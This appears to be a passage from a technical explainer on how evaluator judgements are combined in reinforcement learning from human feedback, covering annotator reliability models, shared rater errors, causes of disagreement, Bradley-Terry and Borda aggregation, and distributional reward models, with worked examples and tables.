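The method assumes that every question has one right answer, that an evaluator's error rates don't depend on how hard the question is, and that evaluators make mistakes independently. All three assumptions are doubtful for preferences. If most evaluators like long summaries, someone who consistently likes short ones will look unreliable.

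A similar method for comparisons multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a separate number k for each evaluator. With a gap of 1, an evaluator with k = 3 chooses the better text 95% of the time, and one with k = 0.2 chooses it 55% of the time. The 2026 statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that k stays the same in every context. The method therefore can't describe an evaluator who judges recipes well and computer code badly.

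### Mistakes that evaluators share

Results can be especially misleading when evaluators' errors are not independent. Torrance (1994) studied such methods for medical tests and found that when some observers make the same mistakes, the methods underestimate those observers' error rates and overestimate everyone else's. If most of OpenAI's evaluators in 2019 did choose copied summaries to save time, Dawid and Skene's method would have assigned them low error rates and assigned a high one to a more careful colleague.

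Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a shared mistake of this kind. They gave language models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously, and collected 1,500 outputs, including summaries and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers rated the quality of the outputs from 1 to 5, and another marked the errors in them. The researchers themselves then checked 300 examples for each type of error.

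Crowd workers missed many factual errors, especially when the writing was assertive. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious answers were shorter, but crowd workers thought they contained more. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this may be partly because good answers sound more assured.

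The workers were not careless. In a related test by the same team, they gave a lower rating to an answer written for a different question more than 97% of the time. Adding more workers would not have corrected the mistake, because the new ones would probably have trusted the assertive answers too. Hosking and colleagues suggested using trained and motivated evaluators, as OpenAI had done in 2020.

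### Why evaluators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of chatbot answers. Evaluators favoured different answers, with at least one strong preference, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

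Zhang and colleagues read samples of these pairs and assigned causes to the disagreements, often more than one per pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, unclear requests in 20% and 22%, and errors in 14% and 24%. The researchers concluded that most disagreement came from individual taste rather than mistakes. But they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the evaluators, and an evaluator who chose a longer answer may have wanted the detail or overlooked a mistake in it. The researchers' agreement with each other about the causes was also only moderate (alpha of 0.68 and 0.62).

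The table below sorts the main causes. The road-trip example comes from *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023), which reanalysed OpenAI's comparisons of summaries. The other examples come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Cause | Example | What more votes would do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | An evaluator doesn't check an answer that recommends the wrong algorithm for a mathematical problem | Correct the mistake, if most people notice it |
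| Unclear instructions | Asked to "pretend you are a postgresql server", one chatbot describes itself as a database and another acts like one | Show which reading is more popular |
| Different weights on several qualities | One answer about gold and silver necklaces has 356 words of advice and the other has 53 | Measure the split without removing it |
| Nearly equal texts | Two summaries of a post about a road trip get 11 votes each | Confirm that they are close |
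| Taste or values | One answer rejects physical discipline for pets and the other lists acceptable ways to do it | Measure the split without removing it |

Clearer instructions can fix some of the problems that more votes can't, and training can teach evaluators to weight qualities in the same way.

### What a 60/40 split can mean

Suppose 60% of evaluators choose summary A and 40% choose B. The Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, whatever the reason for the split. At least three quite different groups of people could have produced it:

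| Group | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | Would say "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A and 80% see no difference and guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

In the first group, the summaries are close and a small reward gap is reasonable. In the second, 40% of people would get a summary they don't want. In the third, nobody prefers B, so A is the safe choice.

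Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that no analysis of anonymous forced choices can separate such cases, however many choices people make. Two changes to the questions can. One is to allow "no preference", which reveals the hidden ties. The other is to ask some people twice. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, then

(disagreement between people) − (disagreement with oneself) = τ/2,

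where τ is the variance between people's average answers. In the table, τ is 0 for the first group, 0.96 for the second and 0.16 for the third.

In the Heidelberg translation study, evaluators comparing translations disagreed with each other 76% as often as expected by chance. When they repeated a comparison, they disagreed with themselves about 49% as often as expected by chance. If chance disagreement was similar in both calculations, roughly a third of the disagreement between evaluators came from persistent differences between them, and the rest came from individual inconsistency. The persistent share may be lower if evaluators remembered their first answers.

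Estimating τ for a single pair takes far more judgements than researchers normally collect. Saravanan and colleagues simulated 512 anonymous judgements per pair and up to 64 repeated ones, whereas most pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have three to five judgements in all. In practice, researchers could estimate how much disagreement persists for a type of question, such as requests for medical advice, but not for each pair.

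Asking people the same question more than once may also show that some have no settled view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether an answer reflects a stable preference before deciding how to combine it with other answers.

Taking majority votes before training hides the split further. If 60% of people favour A, the majority of five randomly chosen evaluators will favour A 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 will do so 85% of the time. A reward model trained on many pairs like this would learn a reward gap between A and B of 0.77 from panels of five and 1.70 from panels of 25. If the split comes from independent mistakes, the larger gap is closer to the truth. But if 40% of people really do prefer B, a larger panel makes the reward model underestimate that share even more.

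### Training on agreed and disputed pairs

Gooding and Mansoor tested whether it is better to train on pairs that evaluators agree about. They made four sets of 2,000 pairs from OpenAI's comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture that matched the range of agreement in the full dataset, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

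The mixture gave the most accurate reward model on 1,267 other comparisons, and the lowest-agreement set clearly gave the least accurate one. The researchers also compared the models' rewards with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations for the best version of each model.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
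| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor concluded that a reward model learns about different qualities from pairs with different levels of agreement. When everyone agrees on a pair, the two texts may differ in some obvious way, so the model learns little from them about finer distinctions. The individual correlations are probably noisy, though. The random sample had nearly the same range of agreement as the mixture, yet its correlation for factual consistency was twice as high.

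The poor result for disputed pairs doesn't show why people disagreed. When a vote is nearly even, the label is weak evidence of which text is better on average, whether the evaluators were guessing or held firm opposite views.

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) treated disagreement as error. They applied Dawid and Skene's method to MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where Zhang and colleagues had found mostly differences of taste. They assumed that each pair of responses has a hidden true preference (A, B or a tie) and estimated it together with each evaluator's reliability. They discarded the ties and gave disputed pairs less weight in training. If five equally reliable people split three to two, the pair counts about 58% as much as a unanimous one.

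The researchers tried this with two language models, three training methods and both datasets. The trained chatbots' length-corrected win rates rose in all 12 combinations. The gains ranged from less than 0.1 to nearly 12 percentage points.

The improvement may not have come from identifying reliable people. The method labelled 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting, so it removed many more disputed pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its evaluators, so Huang and colleagues treated the judgements listed first for each pair as one person's, those listed second as another's, and so on. The method still helped, which suggests that much of the benefit came from giving disputed pairs less influence.

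Language models judged the finished chatbots instead of people. Zhang and colleagues had found that such a judge picked a winner for 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. A test like this can't show whether people with minority tastes are worse off.

### What the reward model can't see

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the evaluator was or which instructions they had. They proved that when there is hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks texts by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a text is preferred to the alternatives.

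A Borda count does not measure how much each person cares. In the researchers' example, a chatbot advises school students about college. Most of its users are well off and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose replacing the grant information benefits 80% of users by 1 point each and harms the other 20% by 10 points each. The change makes users worse off by 1.2 points on average, but it wins 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores the replacement 1.39 higher than the grant information.

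Maximising the average would avoid this, but it can let a few people with extreme views outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. Evaluators may also have a reason to misreport their preferences under a Borda count, as voters sometimes do.

To detect hidden context, the researchers trained reward models to predict a distribution of rewards for each text instead of one number. In the simplest version, each text has a mean reward μ and a standard deviation σ, and

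P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The standard deviation is meant to capture how much the reward varies with the hidden context.

One test used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When the reward model was trained on only one kind, differences between texts accounted for 89% (helpfulness) or 77% (harmlessness) of the variation in reward. When it was trained on both, with no labels to distinguish them, the figure fell to 53%, so the model had picked up the conflict between them. This was an easy case, however, because the two sets of instructions often called for opposite choices.

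A predicted distribution also makes it possible to avoid answers that some people would strongly object to. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked answers by the lowest 1% of their predicted rewards instead of by the mean. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, and the best model using this more cautious ranking did so 13% of the time. The cautious model was 66% accurate at judging helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The researchers did not train chatbots with these reward models.

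Disagreement between ordinary evaluators is harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues first confirmed that it barely affects the scores of standard reward models. A model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings scored the two answers 1.57 points apart when people agreed and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite answers. The researchers then trained a model to predict a mean and a spread, using ties and the strength of each preference. Given one disputed and one agreed pair from MultiPref, it identified the disputed pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for a Bradley–Terry model and 50% for guessing. The two models were equally good at predicting which answer people preferred.

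Comparisons alone also leave the size of the spread undetermined, because doubling every mean and standard deviation in the formula above leaves all its probabilities unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) proved in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that two yes-or-no labels for each text, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good, solve this.

Suppose "acceptable" means a reward of at least 0 and "good" a reward of at least 1. If 84% of people find a text acceptable and 50% find it good, its reward has a mean and standard deviation of 1. If only 69% find it acceptable and 50% find it good, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. These labels are coarse ratings, so comparisons may work best with a few ratings alongside them. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, reward models improved on four datasets, but the extra labels came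 from other reward models or language models, not from people.

Even a correct spread can't explain a disagreement. People who guess and people with firm opposite views can both produce a large one.

### One standard or several

Combining judgements is practical because a company often has to give everybody the same chatbot without knowing who wants what. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, add that a single standard may be better even when a company could adapt to each user, because truth and safety can matter more than individual preference. Trained evaluators can also come to agree, as OpenAI's researchers usually did after discussing a comparison.

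Discussion is less useful when one evaluator wants 53 words about necklaces and another wants 356. They can agree on a rule, but users who weren't in the discussion will still want different lengths.

A company that settles on one standard still has to decide how to combine people's preferences. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally large groups of readers, who assign these rewards to summaries of different lengths:

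| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

Training on comparisons slightly favours the medium summary, although the short and long ones have higher average rewards. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. A company might still reasonably choose the medium summary, because it is the only one that gives every group something. The stronger objection is that standard training favours the medium summary without anyone deciding that it should.

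They also argue that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. Knowing that two judgements came from the same person, even without knowing who it was, allows a better approximation. A separate reward model for each person or group would improve on this, but would need more compute and storage.

Some researchers infer the groups from the judgements themselves. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that estimate which type of evaluator gave each judgement and train a policy for each type. These methods use the same kind of loop as Dawid and Skene, but group evaluators by their preferences instead of their error rates. The survey also reports Chidambaram and colleagues' argument that choices between two texts may not be enough to separate the groups, and that evaluators may need a third option.

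A single model can sometimes serve different people by asking what an unclear request means or by answering several readings of it. Current tests may discourage asking. In a trial by Zhang and colleagues, a language model acting as judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several readings and 6.94 to replies that asked for clarification.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that a project can recruit diverse evaluators and still train its model towards a single preferred answer. PRISM, one of the datasets it discusses, drew on 1,500 people from 75 countries, but a reward model that averages their judgements would lose most of that variety.

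Researchers who keep each person's judgements can choose between these approaches later. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 first appeared with only the combined results, and Zhang and colleagues later released the individual judgements. Because HelpSteer2's evaluators remain unidentified, nobody can tell whether its dissenting votes came from a few people with consistent tastes or from many people making occasional mistakes.
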